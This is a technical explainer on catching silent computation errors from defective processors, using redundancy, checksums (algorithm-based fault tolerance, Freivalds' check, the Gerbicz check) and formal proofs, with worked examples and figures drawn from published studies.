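Screening finds defective processors but does not check the results they have already produced. Redundancy checks real work as it happens by running the same computation at least twice and comparing the results. Two copies can reveal an error but not which result is wrong, while a majority vote among three can usually identify the correct one. The copies can run on duplicate circuits, in the spare capacity of one core, on separate cores or on separate machines. Where they run affects how much extra hardware or computing time is needed and whether the same defective circuit might produce both results.

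### Three copies and a majority vote

*The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed a design for computers in space and military equipment, where repairs during operation were impractical. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them produce.

Suppose each module works with probability r, and failures are independent. The system works in two cases:

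- All three modules work, which has probability r³.
- Exactly two work. There are three ways to choose the failed module, so this has probability 3r²(1 − r).

Adding the two gives **3r² − 2r³**.

At Alibaba's defect rate of 3.61 per ten thousand, r is 0.999639. The chance that at least two of three processors are defective is then about 0.39 per million, more than 900 times lower than the 361 per million for a single processor.

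This is pessimistic in one respect, because two defective processors would rarely get the same computation wrong at the same time. If they did, their wrong answers might differ, and the lack of a majority would at least reveal the problem.

Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because three chips of the same design may share weaknesses. At the rate of the worst design in Alibaba's fleet, 9.29 per ten thousand, the risk rises to 2.6 per million. Voting would not catch a design bug like the Pentium's, since all three chips would give the same wrong answer.

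The formula also assumes a perfect voter. If a single voting program ran on an ordinary processor with Alibaba's average defect rate, the whole system's risk would return to about 361 per million. Lyons and Vanderkulk tripled the voters as well, so that one bad voter would not necessarily bring down the computer.

Redundancy helps most when the parts are already reliable. If r is 0.4, the formula gives 0.352, so three modules are worse than one. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which gives it a 37% chance of finishing. Tripling the whole machine would reduce that chance to 31%. Dividing the machine into 60 modules, tripling each and voting after each would raise the chance to 95% if the voters never failed. With voters that are 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% would take 67 modules and about 3.2 times the original hardware.

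### Lockstep cores

In lockstep, two or more cores execute the same instructions at the same time while hardware compares their outputs. With two cores, a mismatch stops the work before the wrong result can spread. This makes a pair of ordinary cores behave much like the fail-stop processor that most software is written for.

Tandem Computers built its NonStop machines for customers, such as banks, that could not tolerate interruptions. The talk *Software Fault Detection Using Dynamic Instrumentation* uses the later HP NonStop line as its example of lockstepped processors. When the outputs of a pair differed, the pair halted and a backup copy of the program took over on another processor.

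IBM used a similar idea inside a single processor. Its G4 and G5 mainframe chips each had two copies of the units that decode and execute instructions. After a mismatch between the copies, the G5 could return to its last good state and try again. If the fault persisted, a spare processor could take over.

Arm's Cortex-R5, a core for cars and other safety-critical products, can come with a second core that only checks the first. Chip makers often run the checking core a couple of clock cycles behind so that a brief voltage dip does not disturb the same step in both.

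Lockstep barely slows a program, but it uses a second core's silicon and power. A 64-core server chip that paired all its cores would do the work of 32 cores. The two cores also have to stay synchronised. If one pauses to correct a memory error, their outputs can differ in a given cycle even though both are computing correctly.

Lockstep should detect a defect in one core as soon as it changes that core's output. Detection is harder to predict when a defect affects both cores. Wang and colleagues found that a defect often affected every core, but the cores of some chips failed at very different rates, so the outputs of a lockstep pair would probably still differ for most errors.

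### Two threads on one processor

Many processors can run two threads on one core, which lets one thread use circuits that the other leaves idle. Redundant multithreading runs a copy of the same program in each thread and compares their results.

*Dual Use of Superscalar Datapath for Transient-Fault Detection and Recovery* (2001) simulated a design that duplicates the work inside a processor and restarts at the failed instruction after a mismatch. On 11 programs from SPEC, a standard set of processor speed benchmarks, error detection reduced throughput by 2% to 45%. Smolens, Kim and colleagues explain that the two copies compete for execution units, for space in the queues of waiting instructions, and for the circuits that decode and complete instructions. The copies slow each other down most when both need the same resource at once.

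Running both copies as threads on one core needs less hardware than using a second core, but it protects less against defects. If the core's only multiplier is faulty, both threads have to use it.

DAFT, a software system, runs the second thread on another core. It speeds up the program by assuming that most values are correct and sending them to the checking thread only at essential points. On SPEC programs, it was 2.17 times as fast as earlier software of this kind and caught as many faults. Zhang, Lee and colleagues designed it for soft errors, but using a separate core also helps against a defective core.

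### Duplicated instructions

A compiler can add redundancy to a program that runs on ordinary hardware. *Error Detection by Duplicated Instructions in Superscalar Processors* (Oh, Shirvani and McCluskey) describes one such method, called EDDI. The compiler duplicates each calculation and keeps the copy's results in registers that the program does not otherwise use. The program compares the two results before it writes to memory or makes a decision that depends on them. In tests that flipped random bits, 1.5% of the flips had harmful effects, compared with 20% in unprotected programs.

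EDDI also keeps two copies of the data in memory. SWIFT, which Reis, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *SWIFT*, introduced, relies on error-correcting codes to protect memory and duplicates only the work inside the core. In this example, r1, r2 and r3 are the original registers, and s1, s2 and s3 hold the second copies:

| Original program | Program with SWIFT |
|---|---|
| r1 = r2 + r3 | r1 = r2 + r3 |
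| | s1 = s2 + s3 |
| r1 = r1 × 8 | r1 = r1 × 8 |
| | s1 = s1 × 8 |
| | If r1 ≠ s1, report a fault |
| | If r2 ≠ s2, report a fault |
| Store r2 at address r1 | Store r2 at address r1 |

The program checks both the address and the value, because an error in either could corrupt memory. It does not check after every calculation, which saves time and avoids some false alarms. For example, if an error changes a bit that the program later discards, the final values still match.

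SWIFT reads each value from memory only once and copies it to a second register, because another thread could change the value between two reads, and some devices return a different value each time a program reads from them.

Several gaps remain:

- A register can change after the comparison but before the store.
- A value can be wrong when it arrives from memory, in which case SWIFT copies the error and both versions agree.
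- The circuit that carries out the store can fail, since the store happens only once.
- A fault can turn another instruction into a store, or make the program jump to the wrong place.

Across 30 benchmark programs, SWIFT's versions took 1.54 times as long as the originals on average. They took less than twice as long because a processor can carry out several independent instructions at once, so the copies can use otherwise idle capacity. A program that spent most of its time waiting for memory took 1.13 times as long, while a calculation-heavy one took 2.05 times as long. A version with three copies and a majority vote, which can correct errors as well as detect them, took 1.78 times as long on average.

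These results may not carry over to current software and processors, since ITHICA's similar checks more than doubled the running time.

In tests of SWIFT, each program ran 3,000 times with one random register bit flipped per run. SWIFT cut the share of flips that led to a wrong output, a crash or an endless loop from about 14% to 2.4%. It also stopped some programs after flips that would have done no harm.

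### When both copies make the same mistake

A defective core can easily corrupt both copies of a calculation in the same way, whereas a bit flip caused by radiation is very unlikely to. On Meta's core 59, both copies of the file-size calculation would have returned the same wrong answer, so duplicating the instructions would have slowed the program without revealing the error.

Not all defects are this consistent. Wang and colleagues call many of Alibaba's errors highly reproducible, but they mean that a test produces errors frequently. Suppose a test runs an instruction a million times a minute and gets the wrong result in one of those runs. An engineer can easily reproduce this error, but repeating the instruction immediately will almost certainly give the right answer, unless the error depends only on the inputs.

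ITHICA's trial suggests that most defects produce such inconsistent errors at least some of the time. Catching these errors is enough to find a defective server, but not to protect live data, because every missed error can do damage.

Wang and colleagues found that a defective processor often flips the same bits each time, so when both copies of a computation fail, they may well produce the same wrong result.

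Running the second copy on another core avoids most cases where both copies produce the same wrong result. Using a core on a different processor is safer still, since a defect can affect every core on a processor, but moving data between processors takes longer.

Another solution is to give the second copy different numbers. In ED4I, short for "error detection by diverse data and duplicated instructions" (Oh, Mitra and McCluskey, 2002), the second version of the program works with every number multiplied by a constant, so its result should be the original result multiplied by the same constant.

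Suppose an adder's output bit worth 8 is stuck at 0. It calculates 5 + 4 as 1 instead of 9, and repeating the sum gives 1 again. If the second version doubles the inputs, the adder correctly calculates 10 + 8 = 18, because the faulty bit should be 0 in that answer. Half of 18 is 9, which does not match 1, so the program detects the error.

The compiler has to adjust results and comparisons as well as inputs. Doubling both factors in a multiplication makes the product four times as large, and multiplying by a negative constant reverses comparisons such as "less than". Large numbers may no longer fit in a register once multiplied. The method is also poorly suited to encryption and hashing, which manipulate individual bits in ways that multiplication does not preserve. Google's core that consistently miscalculated AES encryption would therefore be easier to catch with a second core.

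### Orthrus: repeating selected operations on another core

*Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks selected parts of cloud applications by repeating them on separate cores. Many such programs have a data path, which performs operations on users' data, such as inserting a record or counting words, and a control path, which receives requests, schedules work and passes data along without changing it. The system repeats only the data path, which avoids most of the complexity. In Memcached, a widely used program that keeps data in memory for fast access, the control path has over 20 times as much code as the data path.

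Programmers mark the data types and operations they want to protect, which took fewer than 20 lines of changes in each application tested. Orthrus then works as follows:

1. The application carries out an operation, such as adding 50 to an account balance of 100.
2. Orthrus saves the result, 150, as a new version and keeps the old one. It also records which versions the operation used and produced.
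3. A validator on a different core repeats the operation with the saved inputs and compares the results.
4. Once no pending check could need the old version, Orthrus deletes it.

Keeping old versions lets the validator work independently. If the application has since withdrawn 30, leaving a balance of 120, the validator can still check the first operation using the original 100. It can also check operations out of order, which saves time.

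Orthrus protects data in the control path with a 16-bit checksum. It calculates the checksum when an operation creates or changes the data, and verifies it when the data moves between the two paths.

If there are too few spare cores to check everything, Orthrus checks a sample. It gives priority to operations it has not checked recently, including previously checked operations called from a different part of the program. It also prioritizes floating-point and vector operations, where fleet operators have found many errors.

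By default, Orthrus does not delay results while it checks them, so a user may receive a wrong answer before the validator finds the error. An optional safe mode holds back results until the checks finish.

Liu and colleagues compared Orthrus with a full replica of each application on a separate server. Masstree and LSMTree are ways of storing and finding data, and Phoenix counted words in 15 gigabytes of text:

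| Application | Speed lost with Orthrus | Speed lost with a full replica | Extra memory with Orthrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memcached | 4% | 40% | 29% |
| Masstree | 6% | 68% | 35% |
| LSMTree | 5% | 38% | 34% |
| Phoenix | 2% | 34% | 3% |

The small losses in speed do not include the cores used by the validator. In these tests, the validator had two cores and Memcached used four. Reserving both validator cores for checking would require 50% more cores, although checking Memcached took only a fraction of one core. Orthrus needs much less extra hardware if the machine already has idle cores.

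Checks finished within an average of 1.6 microseconds for Memcached and 22.6 microseconds for Masstree. For Phoenix, the paper gives an average of 234 milliseconds in one place and 230 microseconds in another. The longer time is more plausible because the validator has to repeat each operation, and a single Phoenix operation can take up to 240 milliseconds.

### How many errors Orthrus catches

The researchers had no defective processors to test, so they changed instructions in the compiled programs to produce wrong results. They counted only changes that silently corrupted users' data:

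| Cores used for checking | Average share of corruptions detected |
|---|---|
| One | 87% |
| Two | 91% |
| Four | 96% |
| As many as the application uses | About 98% |

With one checking core, choosing operations at random would have caught only about 61% of errors, so the sampling method makes a considerable difference. The averages also depend on the size of the application. Phoenix used 16 threads, and a single checking core caught 78% of its errors, while reducing Memcached's validator to one core did not lower its detection rate.

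With as many checking cores as the application used, Orthrus caught 2,431 of 2,491 corruptions and the full replica caught 2,472. Nearly all the errors that only the replica caught began in the control path, where a faulty comparison can make a program skip an operation or run the wrong one. The data's checksum still matches, and the validator doesn't check an operation that never ran. The other three occurred during system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Orthrus reuses the recorded results of these calls instead of repeating them.

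Sampling can also let an error pass into later results undetected. Suppose a defective core calculates 100 + 50 as 140, and Orthrus skips that check. If it later checks the withdrawal of 30, it repeats 140 − 30, gets 110 and accepts the result. Each check repeats an operation without verifying its inputs, so checking later operations cannot make up for missing the first error.

Injected errors are useful for finding such gaps, because the researchers know exactly where each fault is. They also allow a fair comparison between Orthrus and a replica. But they cannot show what share of real corruptions Orthrus would catch, for three reasons:

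- **Frequency.** In the example Liu and colleagues publish, the altered function scrambles a sum every time it runs. A real defect may affect one execution in a million, which gives a sampling system far fewer chances to catch it. Orthrus also checks an operation less often after recent checks, although a defect may appear only once the processor heats up.
- **Location.** The researchers injected twice as many floating-point and vector faults as ordinary arithmetic faults, following Alibaba's findings. Orthrus gives priority to the same kinds of operation, so the test may favour it.
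- **Cache faults.** To imitate cache coherence errors, the researchers altered instructions that threads use around shared data. This does not reproduce a core reading an outdated copy of memory, which was the problem in one of Alibaba's incidents.

The 87% to 96% therefore measures how well Orthrus handles a particular set of artificial faults. A test on processors that operators have quarantined would be much more informative.

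### Replicas on separate machines

A full replica on another server uses different cores and memory and also repeats the control path, but it adds substantial overhead. In the comparison with Orthrus, the Memcached replica system spent 43% of its processor time on communication. Masstree handled many requests in parallel, but its replica had to process related requests one at a time to keep them in the same order.

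Many databases already keep replicas to survive crashes. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft make the replicas agree on the order of changes, but they are designed for faulty machines that stop, and they do not normally compare the results of each computation. This is how one of Google's databases could have a corrupted index on one machine while its other copies were correct.

Byzantine fault tolerance drops the fail-stop assumption and allows for faulty machines sending any answer. In the standard design, tolerating f faulty machines takes 3f + 1 replicas, so tolerating one takes four. The system cannot wait for all four answers, because the faulty machine might never reply, so it has to proceed with three. If the missing machine is merely slow, one of those three answers may be wrong, but the other two can outvote it.

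Even four replicas cannot correct a mistake in the request. If a defective core changes an order from 10 items to 12 before sending it, all the replicas will agree on 12.

### Paying only for critical computations

Wang and colleagues think redundancy is too expensive to use for every application, because so few processors are defective, but that it may suit a few critical applications. At Alibaba's defect rate, duplicating all the work of a million processors would take roughly another million, or about 2,800 extra processors for each defective one. Alibaba's standard tests use about a two-hundredth of the machine time that duplication would. However, tests cannot protect the work done between them, so they are not a direct substitute for duplication.

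Selective redundancy, which repeats only the critical computations, adds much less overhead. If 5% of a service's computing is critical, running that part twice adds about 5% to the total. Selective redundancy also works within a program. In experiments with soft errors, duplicating only critical parts had about 59% less overhead than duplicating everything, and still caught 97% of the data errors and 87% of the instruction errors that full duplication caught.

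Good candidates for running twice are small computations whose errors would be hard to undo and likely to spread damage, such as creating an encryption key or deciding which stored data to delete. Operators of AI training runs can likewise repeat an occasional training step on different hardware.

Choosing which computations to protect is difficult because an error in one that seems minor can do serious damage. Meta lost files because a processor computed a file size incorrectly, and few engineers would have listed that computation as critical.

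## Checking a result with checksums instead of repeating the work

Running a computation twice takes about twice as much computing. The results of some computations must satisfy a mathematical relation that takes much less work to check. Matrix multiplication is the most important example because it makes up most of the work of training and running neural networks. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) showed how to attach checksums to matrices so that a correct multiplication preserves them. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

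### A worked example

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry of a product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. In the following example, each inner pair of brackets is a row:

[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The 50 in the second row and second column is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Huang and Abraham's method uses the inputs to predict what each column and row of the answer should add up to:

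- For the columns, it adds the rows of the first matrix to get (4, 6) and multiplies this by the second matrix. The predictions are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.
- For the rows, it adds the columns of the second matrix to get (11, 15) and multiplies the first matrix by this. The predictions are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

The correct answer has exactly these sums, because adding rows before multiplying gives the same result as adding them afterwards. Now suppose that a defective core calculates 4 × 8 as 40, which turns the 50 into 58:

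| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Predicted sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 2 are both 8 too high, so the error is where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 50. Repeating the multiplication on the same core would have given 58 again. The checksums expose the error because their calculation never multiplies 4 by 8.

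*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) explains how a second, weighted checksum can locate the error using rows alone. This checksum multiplies the first number in a row by 1, the second by 2 and so on, and adds the results. For row 2, the weighted checksum calculated from the inputs is 143, but the faulty row gives 43 + 2 × 58 = 159. Dividing the weighted difference, 16, by the ordinary difference, 8, gives 2, the number of the faulty column.

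Checksums can miss several errors that cancel out. If the correct answer is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], the matrix [[27, 14], [35, 58]] has the same row and column sums, although every entry is off by 8. Huang and Abraham proved that an incorrect result can pass all the row and column checks only if at least four numbers are wrong. Because one faulty processor might make several errors in the same multiplication, they proposed spreading the work over many processors so that each calculates only one or a few entries.

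Checksums also stay valid through matrix addition, transposition (swapping rows and columns) and LU decomposition, a step in solving systems of equations. Other operations have their own checks. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) lists a sum-of-squares check for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. For any pair of inputs, the squares of the outputs add up to twice the sum of the squares of the inputs. For example, the transform of (3, 1) is (4, 2), and the sums of squares are 10 and 20.

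### What the checks cost

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries needs n of them. The column predictions take n² multiplications and the row predictions another n², so the extra work is 2n²/n³, or 2/n. In the two-by-two example this is 100%, so the checks save nothing over repeating the multiplication. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices it is 0.2%. Adding up the inputs and the answer takes about 4n² further additions, and the overhead is about 4/n when all the arithmetic is counted.

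Measured overheads are much higher. Gao and colleagues report an average of 12% for a protected multiplication on Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. One likely reason is memory traffic. A multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, but a sum uses it only once, so the chip spends most of its time during the sums waiting for data.

Suppose an accelerator can do 500 calculations in the time it takes to read one number from memory. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 8,192 calculations for each entry of the answer. Reading each entry again to add it to a checksum takes as long as 500 more calculations, which adds 6% to the multiplication time. Reading both inputs again as well brings the total to 18%.

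A program can avoid most of this delay by calculating the sums while the numbers are already on the chip. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) presents a program that does this on graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI. The program also checks partial results during the multiplication, so it can correct one error before the next occurs.

The savings largely disappear for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros that a program can skip. If each row has only five nonzero numbers, multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a list of n numbers takes 5n multiplications. The check can take another n, or 20% more, regardless of the matrix's size.

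### Freivalds' random check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that works for any pattern of errors. To test whether C is the product of A and B, a program does the following:

1. It makes a list r of n random zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two answers.

To check whether an n×n matrix C is the product of A and B, a program can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes at most 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the original product. The two answers always match if C is correct, and match at most half the time if it is wrong.

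To see why, suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. The mismatch in row i is the sum of that row's errors, each multiplied by the matching number in r. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, changing the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch by the size of the error in column j. The mismatch can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices.

In the example with 58 in place of 50, r = (0, 1) gives (22, 50) from the inputs and (22, 58) from the faulty answer, which reveals the error. With r = (1, 0), the inputs and the faulty answer both give (19, 43), so the check misses it. Using r = (1, 1) is the same as Huang and Abraham's row check, which misses the matrix [[27, 14], [35, 58]]. Freivalds' check catches that matrix with two of the four possible lists.

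Each independent trial at least halves the chance of missing an error. Twenty trials reduce it to less than one in a million and take 60n² multiplications, which saves work if n is well above 60. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) describes a newer version that draws the random numbers from a bell curve. With exact arithmetic, the chance that such numbers cancel an error is zero.

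### Result checkers and the Gerbicz check

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their result checker examines a program's answer to one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. It must almost always reject a wrong answer, and almost always accept an answer from a program that is correct on all inputs. It must also take much less time than solving the problem, so it cannot solve the problem again.

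Sorting is a simple example. To check a sorted list, a program confirms that no item is smaller than the one before it and that the list contains the same items as the input. The second check is needed because a faulty program could return "1, 1, 1" for every list of three numbers. The checker can assign each possible value a random number, add up the numbers for the items in each list, and compare the two totals. The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the time needed to sort by comparisons grows faster. If the checker runs on a different core, a defect in the first core cannot affect it.

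The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project that looks for very large primes, uses a check that needs particularly little computation. To test a candidate N, a computer starts with 3 and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N each time. A candidate with 30 million digits needs about 100 million squarings, and one error can make every later result wrong.

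In 2017 Robert Gerbicz proposed saving the current number after every L squarings and keeping a running product of the saved numbers. Squaring any saved number L times gives the next one, so squaring the running product L times replaces each number in it with the next. Multiplying the result by the starting number, 3, should then give the next running product.

With N = 31 and L = 2, for example, the program starts with 3, squares repeatedly to get 9, 19, 20 and 28, and saves 3, 19 and 28. The product of the first two saved numbers is 57, which leaves 26 when divided by 31. Multiplying 26 by 28 gives 728, which leaves 15. To check this, the program squares 26 twice, which leaves 25 and then 5, and multiplies 5 by 3 to get 15 again. If one squaring had given 21 instead of 20, the last saved number would have been 7 and the new product 27 instead of 15, so the program would have detected the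 error.

Updating the product takes one multiplication per block of L squarings, and each check takes about L squarings. Checking once every L blocks therefore adds about 2L operations for every L² squarings, an overhead of 2/L. With L = 1,000, the program checks once every million squarings and the overhead is 0.2%. If a check fails, the program returns to the last verified number. The project's older test had no comparably strong check, so volunteers had to repeat each test on a second computer.

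### Checksums in storage systems and critical libraries

Many cloud services mainly store and move data, which should arrive unchanged. Google's file system, Colossus, protects data with end-to-end checksums as applications write it, according to *Cores that don't count*. The final recipient verifies these checksums, which can reveal a mistake by any core that copied or forwarded the data along the way, even if every network link and disk worked correctly.

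Such checksums cannot verify a step that changes the data, so Google also uses self-checking versions of critical functions, such as encryption and compression, where one error could do a lot of damage.

A compressor can check its output by decompressing it and comparing the result with the original before the program deletes the original. Decompression is often much faster than compression, so this check takes less time than compressing the data twice. Checking encryption by decrypting the output is no faster than encrypting twice, because decryption usually takes about as long as encryption. The decryption also needs to run on another core, or the check would miss a fault like the one at Google, where the same core's encryption and decryption errors cancelled out.

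Wang and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary protections often fail against defective processors at Alibaba:

- Error-correcting codes and checksums cannot reveal an error that occurred before the processor calculated the check bits.
- Standard error-correcting codes can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but defective processors sometimes flip more. For one number format, 8% of the errors with a recurring pattern had more than two flipped bits.
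- Many checksum programs use vector instructions for speed, and vector units are among the parts in which Alibaba found defects.
- Erasure codes, which storage systems use to rebuild lost data, do not detect wrong data.

Longer checksums can detect many more flipped bits. A more serious problem is that rebuilding lost data can spread an error. Suppose three disks store 5, 9 and their sum, 14. A defective core changes the 9 to 8, and then the disk with the 5 fails. The system calculates 14 − 8 and restores the lost number as 6, so two of the three disks now hold wrong data. Storing a separate checksum with each number would have let the system reject the 8, unless the core had calculated that checksum from the wrong number.

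### Why rounding hides small errors

The matrix example used whole numbers, so any mismatch meant there was an error. Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which computers round after most calculations, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 leaves 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding this to 1.00 gives 1.01.

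A checksum adds numbers in a different order from the multiplication, so rounding usually makes the two results differ slightly even on healthy hardware. The program must tolerate small differences, and it will miss any corruption smaller than the tolerance. Huang and Abraham knew that rounding could cause false alarms but left the analysis to others. They argued that an alarm about a large rounding error is often better than an inaccurate result.

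A common rule sets the tolerance in proportion to K × u, where K is the number of products that make up each entry and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The mathematics behind the rule requires K × u to be at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, calculated it for K = 4,096, a typical size in a language model:

| Number format | K × u | Does the rule apply? |
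|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0005 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 4 | No |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training | 32 | No |

When they used the rule with bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

Gao and colleagues found that an earlier method set tolerances 160 to 4,200 times higher than the actual rounding errors. Their method, which estimates rounding from how much the numbers in each row vary, reduced the gap to between 7 and 20 times for 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and between 48 and 158 times for bfloat16. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each setup.

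Accelerators often multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32-bit form, and round to 16 bits only at the end. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before this rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than a check afterwards can. The earlier check requires changes to the multiplication program, however, and cannot catch an error in the rounding itself or in writing the result to memory.

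Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured what a carefully chosen tolerance misses when the check comes after the rounding. Khosla ran 20,000 bfloat16 multiplications on a graphics processor and recorded about 80 million differences between actual and predicted row sums. From these, Khosla estimated a tolerance that would cause one false alarm in a million multiplications, and then flipped random bits in the results:

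| Position of the single flipped bit | Errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 166 |
| Lower half of the exponent | 138 |
| Sign | 156 |
| Upper fraction bits | 10 |
| Lower fraction bits | 0 |

The check caught 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% target that Khosla had set in advance. It still caught no errors when two or four of the lower fraction bits were flipped. This is a serious weakness against defective processors, because the wrong floating-point results at Alibaba mostly had flipped fraction bits.

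The share of sign flips caught stayed close to 77% from K = 512 to K = 8,192, because the effect of a flip and the normal rounding differences shrank at the same rate. Khosla had expected errors to become harder to detect as K increased. The study used only one type of graphics processor and artificial errors, so the percentages do not predict how many real errors the check would catch.

A severe error can also go undetected if it turns the checksum into "not a number" and the programmer forgot to check for that value separately, because "not a number" never counts as above the tolerance in a comparison. Khosla overlooked such cases in the first analysis, which understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

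### ATTNChecker and the largest errors

*ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of the rounding problem by concentrating on extreme errors, namely infinity, "not a number" and numbers close to the largest a computer can store. Small errors often fade as training continues, but a single infinity can spread through a model and make further training impossible. In the paper's tests, an infinity in one of the matrices had this effect in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

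ATTNChecker protects attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each word should draw on the others. Attention's six matrix multiplications make up more than 99% of its computing work. ATTNChecker divides them into three groups and carries the checksums from one multiplication to the next, so it only checks at the end of each group. It can correct one original error per group, even if the error has spread along a row or column.

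Ordinary checksums cannot locate an infinite error, because dividing one infinite difference by another does not give a column number. ATTNChecker instead searches the row or column for the extreme value and reconstructs the correct one from the predicted sum and the other values. If the second row of the earlier example were (43, ∞), subtracting 43 from its predicted sum of 93 would recover the missing value, 50.

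The researchers tested ATTNChecker on four fairly small language models, including BERT and GPT-2. They inserted one extreme error at a time, in about 5,000 positions in each matrix, and ATTNChecker detected and corrected all of them. It slowed attention by 11% and a whole training step by 7% on average. Memory traffic was again a major obstacle. NVIDIA's standard library used less than 10% of the available memory bandwidth when calculating the checksums, and the team's own code calculated them 13 times as fast. Their optimisations together reduced the overhead on attention by a factor of up to 8.6.

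The perfect score applies only to isolated extreme errors in attention. A defective chip could also make smaller errors, two errors in the same group of multiplications, or errors in another part of the model.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ATTNChecker against a wider range of errors, including some outside the attention computation. ATTNChecker slowed training by 7.65% on one model and 36.7% on another. When they corrupted ten numbers at a time, both models finished with about the same loss (a measure of prediction error) with ATTNChecker as without it. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, unprotected training failed completely, while training with ATTNChecker finished with a noticeably higher loss than normal. A simple test for infinity and "not a number" did almost as well with almost no overhead. Xia and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and many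 of the errors they introduced were of kinds that ATTNChecker was not designed to catch.

### Checksums on defective accelerators

Ma and colleagues tested matrix checksums on 15 machines with accelerators known to corrupt data. They trained a language model and checked the multiplications in all of its linear layers, which multiply data by the model's learned weights. They trained with 32-bit numbers to keep the tolerance valid. The checks raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the other 14.

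The researchers suggest three explanations. The errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance, or they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also made the accelerators less busy, which may have caused fewer errors.

The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers compared the alarms with errors recorded in separate bfloat16 training runs. On some machines, the 32-bit runs may have contained no errors for the checksums to catch. Even the machine that raised frequent alarms had shown only one burst of errors in the bfloat16 runs, so a defect's behaviour in one number format may be a poor predictor of its behaviour in another.

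## What defective hardware does to proofs about software

Checksums and repeated runs test individual results, whereas a formal proof can show, before a program runs, that it gives the right result for every input. Engineers write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. The proofs can rule out programming mistakes, but they assume that the processor executes instructions correctly, and a defective core violates that assumption.

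### What a software proof assumes

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Its developers have proved that its binary code on ARM and RISC-V processors does what its specification describes and nothing more. CompCert is a compiler for the language C. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain what its proof guarantees. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that the C standard leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves in the same way as the original. CakeML, another compiler, has a similar theorem about the machine code it produces.

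These theorems rely on a mathematical model of the processor that describes how each instruction changes the registers and memory. Suppose a program doubles a number x by adding it to itself, and its specification requires the output to be 2x. In the model, the add instruction returns the sum of its inputs, so the output is x + x, which equals 2x. This proves that the program meets its specification as long as the numbers fit in a register.

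Now suppose the program runs on a core whose adder has the output bit worth 8 stuck at 0. Given 5, the program returns 2 instead of 10. There is no mistake in the proof, because the theorem has this form:

**If the processor's instructions behave as the model describes, the output is 2x.**

On this core, the "if" part is false. The theorem is still true, but it no longer tells anyone what the output will be.

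seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is open about this. The kernel's developers write that their predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. They also assume that the hardware runs within its operating conditions. An operator can make sure of that and still get wrong results from a marginal chip.

One purpose of a kernel like seL4 is to stop programs from changing each other's data without permission. If a defective core miscalculates an address while the kernel is setting up a program's memory, that program might gain access to another program's data.

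A proof is still useful on unreliable hardware because it narrows down the possible causes of a failure. When Google changed a low-level library and some servers began to give wrong answers, the new code appeared to be at fault, although it was correct. A proof of the library's correctness would have given the engineers good reason to suspect the processors sooner.

### Why verifying the chip's design does not help

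Researchers have gradually removed other assumptions from these proofs. The proof in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) assumed that the compiler, the kernel's hand-written assembly code and the hardware were all correct. The seL4 project later added a tool that checks the compiler's output, so on some processors the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct.

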